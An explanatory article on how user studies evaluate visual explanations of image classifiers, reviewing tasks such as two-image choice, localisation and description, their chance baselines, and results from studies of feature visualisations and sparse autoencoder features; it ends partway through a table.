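# Testing visual explanations of AI models on human experts: how user studies are designed and what they show

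## What visual explanations show and what it means to call them interpretable

An image classifier is a program that takes a photograph and returns a label, such as "Labrador retriever". Modern classifiers are neural networks, which are long chains of simple arithmetic with millions of adjustable numbers. A training procedure sets these numbers by trial and correction on labelled photographs. No programmer writes down what a Labrador looks like, so an engineer can read every number in the network and still not know why it mistook a dog for a wolf. Researchers therefore build explanation methods, which produce something a person can inspect to understand a model's behaviour. In computer vision, this is usually a picture.

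Researchers who develop a visual explanation method often judge its images by eye. A user study tests that judgement by showing the images to other people, including computer vision experts, and measuring what they can correctly infer about the model. The value of this measurement depends on what the images contain and what researchers mean by calling them interpretable.

### From pixels to activations

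A photograph enters the network as a grid of numbers, with a red, green and blue value for each pixel. In a convolutional neural network (CNN), the dominant design of the 2010s, the first layer runs a set of small pattern detectors over this grid. At every position, each detector multiplies the numbers in a small patch by its own learned weights, adds up the products and typically replaces a negative total with zero. *The Building Blocks of Interpretability* (Olah, Satyanarayan and colleagues, 2018) pictures a layer's output as a cube. Two of its dimensions give the position in the image, and the third gives the detector, which researchers call a channel. Each number in the cube is an activation, which measures how strongly one detector responds at one position.

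The next layer applies its own detectors to that cube instead of to the pixels, and the layer after that does the same to the next layer's output. In GoogLeNet, a mid-2010s classifier used in much of this research (also under the name InceptionV1), early layers respond to edges, and later ones to more elaborate shapes and parts of objects. The last layer converts the final activations into a score for each of 1,000 categories. Vision transformers, which are newer, cut the image into patches and compute a long list of numbers for each patch. They raise the same question of what any one number responds to.

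A unit is a component whose response researchers can measure in this way, either a single neuron (one channel at one position) or a whole channel. They usually average a channel's activations over all positions, so that an image x yields a single number, a(x).

Suppose that one such channel gives high values for photographs of dogs. It may respond to a dog's whole face or only to an eye. Zimmermann, Borowski and colleagues (2021) use these two possibilities in *How Well do Feature Visualizations Support Causal Understanding of CNN Activations?* to illustrate what a good visualisation should tell apart. The difference matters because a channel that responds to eyes might respond just as strongly to a cat, and weakly to a sleeping dog.

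### What people look at

The simplest visual explanation is a natural exemplar, a real photograph from a dataset that makes the unit respond strongly. Researchers run a large dataset through the network, usually ImageNet, which has more than one million labelled photographs. They record a(x) for each image and keep the images with the highest values, often nine. For the dog unit, this would give nine photographs of dogs. These would not show whether the unit responds to the eyes or to the whole face, because the two nearly always appear together.

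Feature visualisation tries to avoid this problem by making an image from scratch. *Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization* (Borowski, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2020) traces the technique, called activation maximisation, to work by Erhan and others in 2009. A computer starts from random noise, works out how a small change to each pixel would alter a(x), changes every pixel in the direction that raises it, and repeats the step many times. Each step replaces x with x + η∇a(x), where ∇a(x) lists the effect of each pixel on the activation and η sets the size of the change. If the unit responds only to eyes, the image should fill with eyes and contain no muzzle. According to *Feature Visualization* (Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert, 2017), the main advantage of optimisation is that it separates what causes a response from what merely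 accompanies the cause.

On its own, however, the procedure tends to produce a noisy image full of fine, meaningless patterns to which the unit still responds strongly. Researchers therefore add constraints, known as regularisation. They may penalise fine detail, although this also suppresses genuine edges. They may shift, rotate and rescale the image slightly between steps so that only robust patterns survive. They may also use a second model to make the image resemble real photographs, but then it is hard to tell what came from the classifier and what came from the second model. Every published image is therefore a compromise between what activates the unit most strongly and what a person can recognise.

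A single picture can also mislead by being incomplete. Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert describe a GoogLeNet unit whose visualisation, with two eyes and downward curves, suggested the top of a dog's head. When they generated several images at once and rewarded differences between them, some had no eyes and one curved upwards. They concluded that the unit responded mostly to the texture of fur. Real photographs broadly supported this, including one of a spoon whose texture and colour were close enough to dog fur to activate the unit.

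A saliency map is a heatmap over a single image, marking the regions that, according to the method, matter for a model's output. Many methods compute it from the gradient, which measures how much the output would change with each pixel. On a photograph of a Labrador, the map might highlight the area around the eyes. This shows where the evidence for the label was, but not which unit detected it. Olah, Satyanarayan and colleagues note that such a map adds together all the channels at each position, so detectors for eyes, fur and faces would all contribute to the same hot spot. Some researchers also draw a heatmap for a single unit to show where in the image it responds.

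All of this assumes that a unit has one meaning to find, and many do not. One GoogLeNet unit responds to cats, to foxes and to the bodies of cars. The usual account of such mixtures is that a network represents more features than it has neurons and so spreads them over shared ones. Chiaburu, Motzkus and colleagues (2026), in *Verifying the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, describe the tool that researchers now commonly use to pull the mixtures apart, the sparse autoencoder. It is a second, smaller network. Its encoder converts the list of p activations at some point in the model into a longer list of m numbers, nearly all of them zero, and its decoder has to rebuild the original activations from that list:

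e ≈ z₁d₁ + z₂d₂ + … + zₘdₘ

Here e is the original list of activations, each d is a fixed direction in the space of possible activations, and each z is the amount of that direction present. A sparse autoencoder feature is one of these directions. If all went well, a sparse autoencoder could split a unit that responded to both dogs' eyes and car headlights into one direction for each.

People can't see a direction directly, so they still have to interpret it through the older kinds of image. In *Capability ≠ Interpretability*, Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues (2026) trained sparse autoencoders on six vision transformers, five of which yielded 7,680 features each, with 38 active for any patch. For each feature in the study, participants saw one synthetic image, nine natural exemplars and nine heatmaps showing where the feature was active. People therefore interpret a sparse autoencoder feature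 from 2026 in much the same way as a feature visualisation from the 2010s, by looking at some images and guessing what they have in common.

### Feeling, predicting and being right

Lipton complained in *The Mythos of Model Interpretability* (2016) that few people who recommend interpretability say precisely what it means. Calling a picture interpretable can mean that people feel they understand the model after seeing it, that they can predict what the model will do, or that what they now believe about the model is true. Each claim needs its own evidence, and studies have found cases where one of these claims held and another did not.

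How people feel about an explanation is easiest to measure, because researchers only have to ask. *Can AI Help Explain AI?* (2026) reports that ratings of "perceived understanding" and "perceived trust" both rose when a language model's written commentary accompanied a visual explanation. Such ratings don't measure whether people can predict the model better. In *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?*, Hong and Roth (2026) measured both prediction and confidence. Participants guessed a language model's answers to yes-or-no questions and rated their confidence on a five-point scale. They guessed more accurately when they could also read the model's explanations. With vision models, however, Colin and colleagues found that confidence could be misleading. Of the six models, participants were most confident when describing features of DINOv2, a widely used model from Meta,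 but they did worst on it when pointing to where a feature would be active in a new image.

A person can also predict a unit's behaviour correctly while being wrong about what it responds to. Suppose someone thinks the dog unit responds to faces when it actually responds to eyes. Their predictions will be right for almost every photograph of a dog, because a dog's face almost always has visible eyes. Only an unusual image, such as a face with a hand over the eyes, would expose the mistake.

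*Does Explanation Correctness Matter?* (Baer, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar result from an experiment with 200 people. The researchers used curves instead of photographs so that participants could not rely on visual common sense. They also simulated the AI so that they knew its exact rule, which depended on whether a particular stretch of the curve contained a peak or a valley. A heatmap marked that stretch, more precisely for some groups than for others. Even in the group with perfectly accurate heatmaps, participants' predictions were only 69% accurate on average, against 50% for guessing, and only 14 of 51 participants named the right pattern when asked what the AI had used. Some people predicted well but named the wrong pattern. Participants' own ratings tracked their accuracy only when the heatmaps were fully correct. This makes ratings hard to rely on in practice, because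 users of a real model cannot tell whether its explanations are correct. The analyses of ratings and descriptions were exploratory, and results may differ for photographs, where people can draw much more on intuition.

A visual explanation can fail in two ways. It may misrepresent the network, or it may represent the network correctly but lead the reader to a wrong conclusion. The first is a failure of faithfulness, the degree to which an explanation matches what the model computes. A picture's faithfulness doesn't depend on how easy it is to read. *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, a 2020 opinion piece about language models, argues for treating faithfulness as a separate criterion from the other things people want from an interpretation.

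### Three ways to evaluate an explanation

In *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning*, Doshi-Velez and Kim (2017) introduced the standard vocabulary for testing such claims. They observed that most evaluation at the time rested on some notion of "you'll know it when you see it", and sorted the alternatives by how much human work each involves.

Application-grounded evaluation tests explanations with real users doing the real task. For example, engineers might use visualisations to find out why a classifier misses dogs in sunglasses, and the researcher would count how many found the cause. Doshi-Velez and Kim recommend using explanations written by other humans as a baseline. This approach gives the most direct evidence and is the most expensive. Human-grounded evaluation keeps human participants but simplifies the task, so researchers can recruit lay people in larger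 numbers and control the conditions. Functionally-grounded evaluation scores explanations without human participants, using a formal property such as sparsity as a proxy for quality.

Doshi-Velez and Kim consider this last approach most suitable once experiments with people have validated the stand-in. That condition is far from met for sparse autoencoders. Chiaburu and colleagues compared the established automatic interpretability measures for vision models and found that they correlated neither with one another nor with a further score that the team had checked in a user study.

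Two human-grounded tasks have shaped most later experiments. In forward simulation, a person sees an explanation and an input and must predict the model's output. In counterfactual simulation, the person also sees the model's output and must say how to change the input to get a different output chosen by the experimenter. Both tasks measure how well people can predict the model's behavior. Doshi-Velez and Kim also list a simpler task, asking people which of two explanations they find better, but this records a preference and so measures feeling rather than prediction.

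Hase and Bansal, in *Evaluating Explainable AI* (2020), call a model simulatable when a person can predict its behaviour on new inputs. They value this property because it indicates that the person understands why the model behaves as it does. The results of Baer and colleagues weaken but do not refute that inference. A person who can predict a unit's behaviour may still be wrong about the reason for it, though someone who cannot predict it has not shown much understanding. Counterfactual tasks make correct predictions better evidence of understanding, because a well-chosen change to the image can show whether a unit responds to the eye or to the face.

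### Why a convincing picture still needs a test

In *Towards falsifiable interpretability research*, Leavitt and Morcos (2020) argue that pictures call for more suspicion than most kinds of evidence. Neural networks are too large for anyone to grasp directly, so researchers turn to images and single examples, which suit human intuition. But intuition responds to vividness. "An evocative graphic can elicit a strong feeling of comprehension", they write, whether or not it is faithful to what it depicts, so the feeling is not evidence of faithfulness. Researchers who judge images by eye can also pick flattering examples without meaning to, or see in an ambiguous image what they already believed. Leavitt and Morcos point to saliency methods as a case where this went wrong, because some gave nearly identical maps after researchers had scrambled the network's learned numbers.

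An essay from the research project Explainable Intelligent Systems argues that researchers who use feature visualisation repeatedly adjust the procedure and keep the changes that make the images easier to understand. The images then look intelligible partly because people selected the procedure for that result, so their intelligibility is weak evidence that the network itself is intelligible. The essay still considers the images useful for exploration, as a source of hypotheses for others to test.

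Leavitt and Morcos likewise want to keep intuition as a starting point, but they ask for claims that an observation could prove false. Their example concerns neurons that respond selectively to some feature. The claim that "feature-selective neurons are the foundation" of a network's function is too vague to be proved false. Predicting that such neurons exist is testable but weak, because their existence would not show that the network needs them. A better hypothesis predicts that switching them off will lower the network's accuracy. The strongest one predicts on which images accuracy will fall and by how much, and compares this with a rival hypothesis that the network relies on patterns spread across many neurons.

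The dog unit can be treated the same way. The claim "This unit detects dog faces" is a finding only if it rules something out. If the unit needs a face, its activation should stay fairly high when a patch covers the eyes and drop when everything except the eyes is removed. If it responds to eyes alone, the reverse should happen. A person who has learned from the visualisation which explanation is right should be able to predict the effect of each change.

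Olah, Satyanarayan and colleagues devote a section of their article to how far readers should trust their visualisations. They report checking what a unit meant by looking at images across the whole range of its activations, but they knew what they expected to find. Leavitt and Morcos complain that many studies skip controlled experiments with human participants, even when the stated purpose of a method is to inform humans.

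Experts are a natural group for such experiments. Many of these tools, such as a layer-by-layer display of GoogLeNet's channels, are made for people who build or study networks. A lay participant may fail to read a feature visualisation because they don't know what a channel is. This is less likely to explain a failure by someone who works with CNNs, so the problem is more likely to lie in the picture, the task or the idea that the unit has a readable meaning at all. Experts may also differ from lay people because, according to Doshi-Velez and Kim, experience changes the chunks into which people organise information, and therefore how sophisticated an explanation they can use. Borowski and colleagues, who hold that an explanation should also serve anyone affected by an algorithm's decision, tested both groups and expected the experts to do better.

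## The task participants are given and how answers are scored

Borowski and colleagues could compare experts with lay people because their task had right and wrong answers. The designer of such a task must decide what participants see, which answer counts as correct and how well a person would do by guessing. A score of 60% is weak if guessing yields 50% and strong if it yields 25%. The table lists the main tasks, starting with those that reveal least about the model.

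| Task | What the participant sees | What counts as correct | Score from guessing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preference | Several explanations of one prediction | Nothing, since the answer is a vote | None |
| Recognition | The part of a photograph that an explanation marks as important | The object in the photograph | 25% with four options |
| Agreement | One explanation of one prediction | Whether the prediction was right | 50% |
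| Distinction | Explanations for four possible classes | The true class | 25% |
| Output prediction | The same four explanations | The class the model chose | 25% |
| Two query images | Reference images for a unit and two new photographs | The photograph with the higher activation | 50% |
| Two occlusions | Reference images and two copies of a photograph, each with a different area covered | The copy with the higher activation | 50% |
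| Localisation | An explanation of a feature and one new photograph | A click where the feature is active | 0.5 for a spot of average activation |
| Description | An explanation of a feature | Words that fit the feature's images | About 0.19 for an unrelated description |

### Preferences and recognisable objects

Asking people which explanation they like best takes little preparation. *Challenges in Evaluating Explanation Methods for Static and Evolving Data* (Stefanowski, 2026) describes an online survey completed by 148 students and research staff. They saw photographs of familiar animals, each with up to six explanations, and picked up to two favourites. ProtoPNet, a classifier that compares parts of a photograph with image patches from its training data, received the most points of the three methods, with 1,045. ACE, which searches for recurring visual concepts, received 763, and RISE,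 which hides random parts of the photograph and records how the output changes, received 643.

The votes had no right or wrong answers, so these totals can't be compared with a guessing rate. The survey also asked which parts of each animal mattered most for recognising it, and the votes partly followed those expectations. For example, respondents who expected a zebra's stripes to matter tended to favour ProtoPNet. If the network had recognised zebras by the grass around them, an accurate heatmap would have highlighted the grass and probably lost the vote. Respondents with experience of explanation methods leaned towards ProtoPNet, while those without it leaned towards ACE.

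A recognition task has a correct answer, but that answer is about what the photograph shows, not about the model. *MorphoSHAP* (Prabhakaran, Rocchi and Franchi, 2026) tested a method that divides an image into connected shapes and estimates how much each one contributed to a prediction. The 43 participants saw a heatmap beside a copy of the photograph in which only the most important region was visible. The visible area was the same size for every method, to keep the comparison fair. Participants answered the question "What is this object?" by choosing one of four classes or "Not sure".

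The paper calls this task forward simulation, Doshi-Velez and Kim's term for predicting a model's output from an explanation, but participants had to name the object rather than predict the model's answer. Suppose a classifier labelled a photograph "Labrador" because of the lawn behind the dog. Most people would fail if shown a faithful explanation, which would leave only the lawn visible, while nearly everyone would succeed with an unfaithful one that left the dog's head visible. Explanations therefore score well when they show the object, whether or not the model relied on it.

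Participants named the object correctly in 91.7% of trials with Grad-CAM, a standard heatmap method, and in 89.7% with MorphoSHAP. Two other region-based methods reached 85.6% and 81.6%. The same people then saw the whole photograph, its label and all four heatmaps, and chose the clearest and most accurate explanation. MorphoSHAP received 60.1% of these votes and Grad-CAM only 15.2%, even though Grad-CAM had the highest recognition rate. Prabhakaran and colleagues found a significant overall difference between the four methods and concluded from it that MorphoSHAP improves recognition. But their test does not show which methods differ, and Grad-CAM scored higher than MorphoSHAP.

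### Judging a classifier's predictions

*HIVE* (Kim, Meister and colleagues, 2021) tested something closer to practical use, whether explanations help people notice when a classifier is wrong. The researchers ran 19 studies, each with 50 participants recruited through the crowd-work site Amazon Mechanical Turk. Most of the studies used photographs of 200 bird species, which few lay people can tell apart, and the researchers hid the species names. This made it hard for participants to answer from their own knowledge of birds.

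In the agreement task, participants see one photograph with one explanation and rate how confident they are that the model's prediction is right. In the distinction task, they see explanations for four candidate species and choose the correct species. For two of the explanation methods, participants also choose the species they think the model predicted. This third task, output prediction, is the closest of the three to forward simulation.

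The studies covered four methods: Grad-CAM, ProtoPNet, BagNet (a classifier that adds up evidence from small image patches) and ProtoTree (which arranges learned patches in a decision tree). The table gives the results for birds.

| Method | Agreement: right predictions accepted | Agreement: wrong predictions accepted | Distinction: true species chosen when the model was right | Distinction: true species chosen when the model was wrong |
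|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | 72.4% | 67.2% | 71.2% | 26.4% |
| BagNet | 75.6% | 57.6% | 45.6% | 32.0% |
| ProtoPNet | 73.2% | 53.6% | 54.5% | – |
| ProtoTree | 66.0% | 62.8% | 33.8% | – |

In the agreement task, someone who always answered "right" would accept every right prediction and every wrong one, so neither acceptance rate means much alone. With Grad-CAM, participants accepted 72.4% of the right predictions and rejected 32.8% of the wrong ones. Their average accuracy was therefore 52.6%, barely above the 50% expected from guessing.

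Kim and colleagues call the tendency to accept wrong predictions "confirmation bias" and conclude that explanations create trust. Their data cannot show how much the explanations contributed to this tendency, because no group judged predictions without them. They reasoned that such a group would have had no relevant information, since species names were hidden, but it would still have shown how often people call a prediction right by default.

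The distinction task avoids this problem because a participant inclined to say yes still has to choose among four options. Its results also show that Grad-CAM's heatmaps often helped participants identify the model's prediction but not recognize when it was wrong. When the model was wrong, participants identified its chosen species in 53.6% of cases, about twice the guessing rate, but found the true species in only 26.4%.

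Participants often failed to predict BagNet's output from its heatmaps, even though the heatmaps represented the model's computation correctly. BagNet always chooses the class with the most strongly activated heatmap, so participants only had to find the reddest of four. They did so in 50.4% of cases when the model was right and in 30.0% when it was wrong, presumably because the four heatmaps looked too similar.

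Low scores can also mean that participants misunderstood the task. Kim and colleagues checked this for ProtoTree by giving participants a simple decision tree and asking whether its prediction was right. Participants answered 86.5% of these questions correctly, so trouble with decision trees in general does not explain their poor results. Participants in the studies rated their understanding of the methods at 3.8 out of 5 after the task and at 3.5 after seeing their scores.

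A later pilot study in *Keeping Parts Honest* (Tomczyk, Collyer-Hoar and Williams, 2026) adapted these tasks to newer models. The paper introduces IsoPartFormer, a classifier that scores each part of a bird from that part's pixels alone and adds separate scores for pairs of parts. The contributions it displays add up exactly to its decision. They predicted the effects of removing parts from photographs with a rank correlation of 0.94, compared with 0.34 for the best competing part-based model.

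People gained much less than these figures might suggest. Each of the 33 participants answered three questions per method in each task, which gave 99 answers per method and task. They picked the true species in 43.4% of distinction trials with IsoPartFormer, 40.4% with Grad-CAM, 39.4% with ProtoViT and 25.3% with PDiscoFormer. ProtoViT and PDiscoFormer, like IsoPartFormer, are part-based classifiers. Only the difference between IsoPartFormer and PDiscoFormer was significant (p = 0.02, uncorrected for multiple comparisons). In the agreement task, Grad-CAM led with 64.6%, against 53.4% for IsoPartFormer, averaged over right and wrong predictions. A study this small could have missed a moderate advantage for IsoPartFormer, but it offers no evidence that IsoPartFormer's explanations were easier to use than Grad-CAM's.

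Tomczyk and colleagues also report that participants anticipated IsoPartFormer's decisions most often, in 51.5% of trials. To get this figure, they counted how often a participant's distinction answer matched the model's choice. But the instructions asked participants for the true species and warned that the model could be wrong. Kim and colleagues asked separately what the model had predicted, which is a better test of whether people can anticipate a model.

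### Choosing between two images

These tasks concern a model's final answer. To test whether people understand a single unit inside the network, researchers ask them to predict its activation. The standard version, which Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel, in *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models* (2023), applied to nine networks, works as follows:

1. The researchers rank the photographs in ImageNet by how strongly they activate the unit.
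2. On the right of the screen, the participant sees nine reference images that activate it strongly. These are either natural exemplars or feature visualisations.
3. On the left are nine reference images that activate it as little as possible.
4. Two query images appear in the middle, one from near the top of the ranking and one from near the bottom.
5. The participant chooses the query image that better matches the right-hand set and gives a confidence rating from 1 to 3.

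The question mentions only matching images, so participants don't need to know what a unit is. For the dog unit, someone who chose a new image of a dog over a new image of a landscape would be correct, even if they thought the unit responded to fur.

The 2021 study of causal understanding by Zimmermann, Borowski and colleagues made such mistaken beliefs easier to detect. Participants saw two copies of the same photograph, each with a patch over a different area, and chose the one they thought would activate the unit more. If one patch covers a dog's eyes and the other its muzzle, knowing that the unit responds to dogs isn't enough to choose between them.

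Zimmermann and colleagues used the easier task in 2023 to test whether larger networks are easier to understand. They might be, because they have more units and so might not need to pack several features into one, and because networks trained on more data make decisions more like those of people. The study compared nine networks, ranging in size from GoogLeNet, with 6.8 million adjustable numbers, to ConvNeXt-B, with 89 million. Two of the nine were trained on 400 million images with CLIP, a method that learns to match pictures with captions. The researchers collected more than 130,000 responses on 767 units.

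The researchers found no gain from scale. Participants who saw natural exemplars scored around 80% on every network, and none of the newer networks beat GoogLeNet. The networks' accuracy on ImageNet ranged from about 60% to 85% but did not predict how well people understood their units. Most differences between networks were not significant. They had planned the study to detect differences of ten percentage points, which they considered large enough to matter in practice, so it could have missed smaller ones.

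A score of 80% also overstates what people had understood, because they could match the photographs that activated a unit most but knew much less about how it would respond to others. For two of the networks, Zimmermann and colleagues repeated the experiment with less extreme query images and the same kind of reference images. When the strongly activating photograph came from the 99th percentile instead of the very top, accuracy fell sharply with natural exemplars and almost to chance with feature visualisations. These photographs are unlikely to trigger a different kind of response from the unit, because the researchers found that activations formed a single smooth peak with no separate cluster at the top.

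### Getting the answer by elimination

Colin and colleagues found another reason to doubt these scores. In one trial, the weakly activating reference images made it obvious that the unit did not detect corn. A participant could therefore reject the query image of corn and choose the other without knowing what the unit responded to.

To measure how often this helps, they reran the task for two of the nine networks. They kept the weakly activating images but replaced the strongly activating ones with images from the middle of the ranking, at position 25,000 out of 50,000. These contained almost no information about the unit, so participants who relied on them should have scored 50%. Participants actually scored 60.0% for ResNet-50, a convolutional network (62 participants and 2,480 trials), and 53.6% for ViT-B/32, a vision transformer (46 participants and 1,840 trials). Both scores were significantly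 above chance.

The original study had put ResNet-50 slightly ahead, at 83% against 80%. Colin and colleagues subtracted each network's own baseline:

ResNet-50: 83 − 60.0 = 23.0 points

ViT-B/32: 80 − 53.6 = 26.4 points

The order reverses. (The paper prints 27 for the transformer, probably because its authors used less rounded figures.)

However, the reversal holds only if subtracting the baseline is the right correction. ResNet-50's baseline of 60% leaves 40 points to gain, while ViT-B/32's baseline of 53.6% leaves 46.4. ResNet-50 gains 23.0 of its 40 points (57.5%) and ViT-B/32 gains 26.4 of its 46.4 (56.9%), so the two networks are practically equal by this measure. The baselines are also uncertain by about two points in either direction. The control experiment therefore gives good reason to distrust the published ranking but does not establish the opposite one.

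Participants who answer by elimination still know something true about a unit, such as that it ignores corn. But elimination helps more with some networks than with others, and the gap between the two measured here is 6.4 points. Nobody has measured the baselines of the other seven networks, so small differences among the nine may be artefacts. Uneven baselines would have been less likely to obscure a gain from scale of well over ten points.

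### Pointing and describing

Colin and colleagues replaced the choice between two images with tasks that participants can't answer by eliminating a wrong option. In the localisation task, participants study the images and heatmaps for a sparse autoencoder feature, then click where in a new photograph they expect the feature to be active.

To score the click, the researchers compute a RISE heatmap of the feature for that photograph and find the value at the clicked spot. They call the share of the heatmap's pixels with a value no higher than this p. The raw share would be hard to compare between features, because some are active in one small area and others across half the image. The researchers therefore also calculate p_μ, the share of pixels with a value no higher than the heatmap's mean. The score s is then:

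s = 0.5 − 0.5 × (p_μ − p) / p_μ, if p is below p_μ

s = 0.5 + 0.5 × (p − p_μ) / (1 − p_μ), otherwise

A click on a spot of exactly average activation scores 0.5, and a click on the peak scores 1. Suppose a feature responds to a dog's eyes, and 80% of pixels have activations at or below the mean (p_μ = 0.8). A click on a spot with higher activation than 90% of pixels (p = 0.9) scores 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.1/0.2 = 0.75. For a more diffuse feature with p_μ = 0.5, a click with the same p would score 0.9.

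Colin and colleagues describe 0.5 as chance, but a person clicking at random would not always average 0.5. In the example with the dog's eyes, 80% of random clicks would fall below the mean and score 0.25 on average, while the other 20% would average 0.75, for an overall average of 0.35. Real guessers would probably do better, because people tend to click on the main object. The researchers chose features that contributed most to the classification of particular photographs, and many of these are likely to be active on that object. A group that clicked without seeing any explanation would show how much this habit helps, but the paper reports no such group.

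In the description task, participants see the same kind of explanation, write one short sentence about what the feature represents and rate their confidence from 1 to 5. The researchers score the sentences for plausibility and agreement. To measure plausibility, they crop a small square around the most active spot in each of the nine exemplars. A CLIP model converts the crops and the sentence into lists of numbers, and the score is the average similarity between the sentence and the crops. Scores ranged from 0.13 to 0.35, and sentences paired with images of an unrelated feature averaged 0.19. To measure agreement, the researchers use a language model to compare the sentences different people wrote about the same feature.

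The crops are meant to reward precision. For a feature active around a stingray's eyes, "stingray" and "stingray's bulging eyes" both scored 0.312 when CLIP compared them with full photographs. With crops, the vaguer description scored 0.261 and the more precise one 0.290. Even so, a participant who only named the main object would usually score above 0.19 without identifying the feature, and several people who did this would agree with one another.

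### Results for six models

Colin and colleagues applied both tasks to six vision transformers. Two were trained on labelled photographs, the traditional supervised method, and the other four were foundation models, which are large general-purpose models trained without such labels. The researchers analysed about 13,400 responses from 377 people. The table gives each model's median localisation score, multiplied by 100, along with its plausibility, agreement and confidence scores.

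| Model | Training | Localisation | Plausibility | Agreement | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B | Labelled photographs | 86.0 | 0.273 | 0.519 | 3.61 |
| ViT-S (smaller) | Labelled photographs | 80.3 | 0.274 | 0.493 | 3.43 |
| CLIP | Images with text | 79.7 | 0.266 | 0.440 | 3.51 |
| DINOv3 | Images alone | 79.6 | 0.260 | 0.458 | 3.41 |
| SigLIP | Images with text | 71.4 | 0.253 | 0.443 | 3.38 |
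| DINOv2 | Images alone | 71.0 | 0.259 | 0.433 | 3.68 |

All four foundation models scored below ViT-B, the supervised model of the same size, on localisation and on both description measures. Participants felt most confident about DINOv2, but it came last on localisation and agreement and second to last on plausibility. They felt least confident about SigLIP, which had similar accuracy scores, so their confidence did not reflect that the two models were about equally hard to interpret.

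This mismatch is easy to exaggerate. Average confidence varied only from 3.38 to 3.68, and it came from the description task, whereas DINOv2's largest shortfall was in the clicking task. The result shows that confidence is a poor guide to which model people understand best, but not that people were wildly overconfident about DINOv2.

Colin and colleagues also conclude that interpretability is unrelated to capability, because their interpretability scores did not correlate significantly with performance on classification or on two tasks that involve separating objects. Six models are too few to support this conclusion, since even a correlation of 0.82 only just reached significance (p = 0.048). The correlations with classification and with semantic segmentation, which labels every pixel by category, were all negative, between −0.48 and −0.77, so a trade-off between capability and interpretability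 remains possible. The data do support the narrower finding of the 2023 study that more capable models have not become easier to interpret.

The best predictor was locality, the degree to which a feature's activity is concentrated in a small part of the image. Models with more concentrated features scored higher on all three measures, with correlations from 0.82 to 0.99. This makes sense, since a small active area gives people something definite to look at. Zimmermann and colleagues found no reliable relationship of this kind among individual units. The results may differ because the later study used sparse autoencoder features instead of units, or because it compared only six model averages.

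### Testing the new scores

The two-image task scores answers against the unit's measured activation, while the localisation score compares them with a heatmap. An explanation method produces that heatmap, so it may misrepresent what the unit responds to. Participants had also studied RISE heatmaps of the feature before clicking, so someone who had only learned what RISE tends to highlight could score well.

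Colin and colleagues tested this by scoring the same clicks against heatmaps from another method, HSIC. Every model's score fell. ViT-B stayed first, but its lead over the best foundation model shrank from 6.3 points to 1.4. ViT-S dropped from second place to fourth, behind DINOv3 and CLIP, and SigLIP replaced DINOv2 at the bottom. The two rankings correlated at 0.71, which was not significant with six models (p = 0.111). The researchers say the broad order held, which is fair for the gap between the top four models and the bottom two, but the advantage of supervised models depends heavily on which method's heatmaps are treated as correct.

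The sparse autoencoders could also have distorted the comparison, because retraining one from a different starting point produces a partly different set of features. For CLIP and DINOv3, only about half of the features had a close match in a second run. When the researchers kept only the matched features, both supervised models still scored higher on localisation than all four foundation models.

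Plausibility has a similar weakness, because the CLIP model that scores the descriptions is also one of the six models under test. Colin and colleagues rescored all the descriptions with six other models that compare images with text. ViT-B always came first and SigLIP last among the five models of equal size. The order in between was less stable, and CLIP fell from second to fourth with one of the new scorers.

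Changing the scorer cannot show whether a description matches what activates the feature. "A dog's eye" and "a dark, shiny circle" might fit the same nine crops equally well, although only one is correct. Colin and colleagues acknowledge that their score is a stand-in, because there is no reliable way to check a sentence against an internal feature of these models. New images could show which description is correct. If photographs of black buttons activated the feature as strongly as photographs of dogs' eyes, it would be "a dark, shiny circle".

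## Comparison conditions and the choice of images

Someone who correctly predicts which photograph will activate a unit may have learned this from the explanation, or may have guessed from the photographs alone, for example by assuming that the network responds to the dog and not to the sky behind it. A single score can't distinguish the two, so researchers give the same task to people who see a different explanation, or none, and compare the scores. The table lists the main conditions they have compared with feature visualisation.

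| Comparison | What participants see | What the gap measures |
|---|---|---|
| No references | Only the query images | Whether synthetic images help at all |
| Natural exemplars | Photographs that activate the unit strongly | Whether making images from scratch adds anything to a search through a dataset |
| Mixed references | Some synthetic images and some photographs | Whether the two kinds complement each other |
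| Blurred references | Photographs with everything blurred except the area that matters most to the unit | Whether pointing to the right area helps more than a synthetic image |
| Rule of thumb | Nothing, because a fixed rule picks the answer | How much of the score requires no knowledge of the unit |

Finding natural exemplars takes little more than sorting a dataset, so the extra work of making synthetic images is hard to justify if people don't learn more from them than from the photographs.

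### Photographs against synthetic images

Borowski and colleagues included natural exemplars as a simple baseline for the feature visualisations of Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert. In Experiment I, ten people familiar with CNNs judged 45 GoogLeNet units, each a whole channel. The researchers chose five units from each of the network's nine main blocks, four at random and one because its visualisation looked easy to interpret.

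For each unit, participants did the two-image task with synthetic references, with photographs as references, and with no references. The query images were always photographs, but they differed between conditions so that participants could not reuse an earlier answer. Each participant completed all three conditions, so a few unusually able participants could not skew the comparison.

Participants chose correctly in 82% of trials with synthetic references and in 92% with photographs. Without references, they were correct in close to 50% of trials, so the query images alone were almost no help. When participants answered correctly, they were also about 3.7 seconds faster on average with photographs than with synthetic images, and more often very confident.

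Participants did better with photographs in most layers of the network, though not for every unit. For one unit in a late layer, nine of the ten participants answered correctly with photographs and only four with synthetic images. For another, in the last block, the numbers were reversed. Borowski and colleagues thought such units were hard because the reference images varied too much for a common theme to stand out. In an early layer, the photographs clearly showed that one unit distinguished horizontal from vertical stripes, while the synthetic images left the orientation unclear. Even so, seven participants answered correctly with the synthetic images and eight with the photographs.

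The researchers also asked participants to rate, from −100 to +100, how intuitive the synthetic images were as an explanation of the photographs that activated the same unit. They used three units that Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert had selected as easy to interpret. Ratings varied widely between participants and averaged near zero. In Experiment II, where participants gave ratings before and after the main task, practice significantly raised the rating of only one unit. A few participants said that the synthetic images were exhausting to understand.

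### How many reference images

Experiment II tested whether it matters how the images are presented. Some publications show one synthetic image per unit and others show several, with or without weakly activating images. Participants in Experiment I had also said that the weakly activating images were an important clue because they sometimes ruled out one of the answers. Experiment II had 23 participants and 80 units, and it varied the number of reference images (one or nine) and whether weakly activating images appeared.

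Zimmermann and colleagues later repeated the main comparison online, with 130 people in each condition. They chose this number to have an 80% chance of detecting an effect half the size of the original. Each person saw only one kind of reference image.

| Experiment | Participants | Units | References | Photographs | Synthetic images |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
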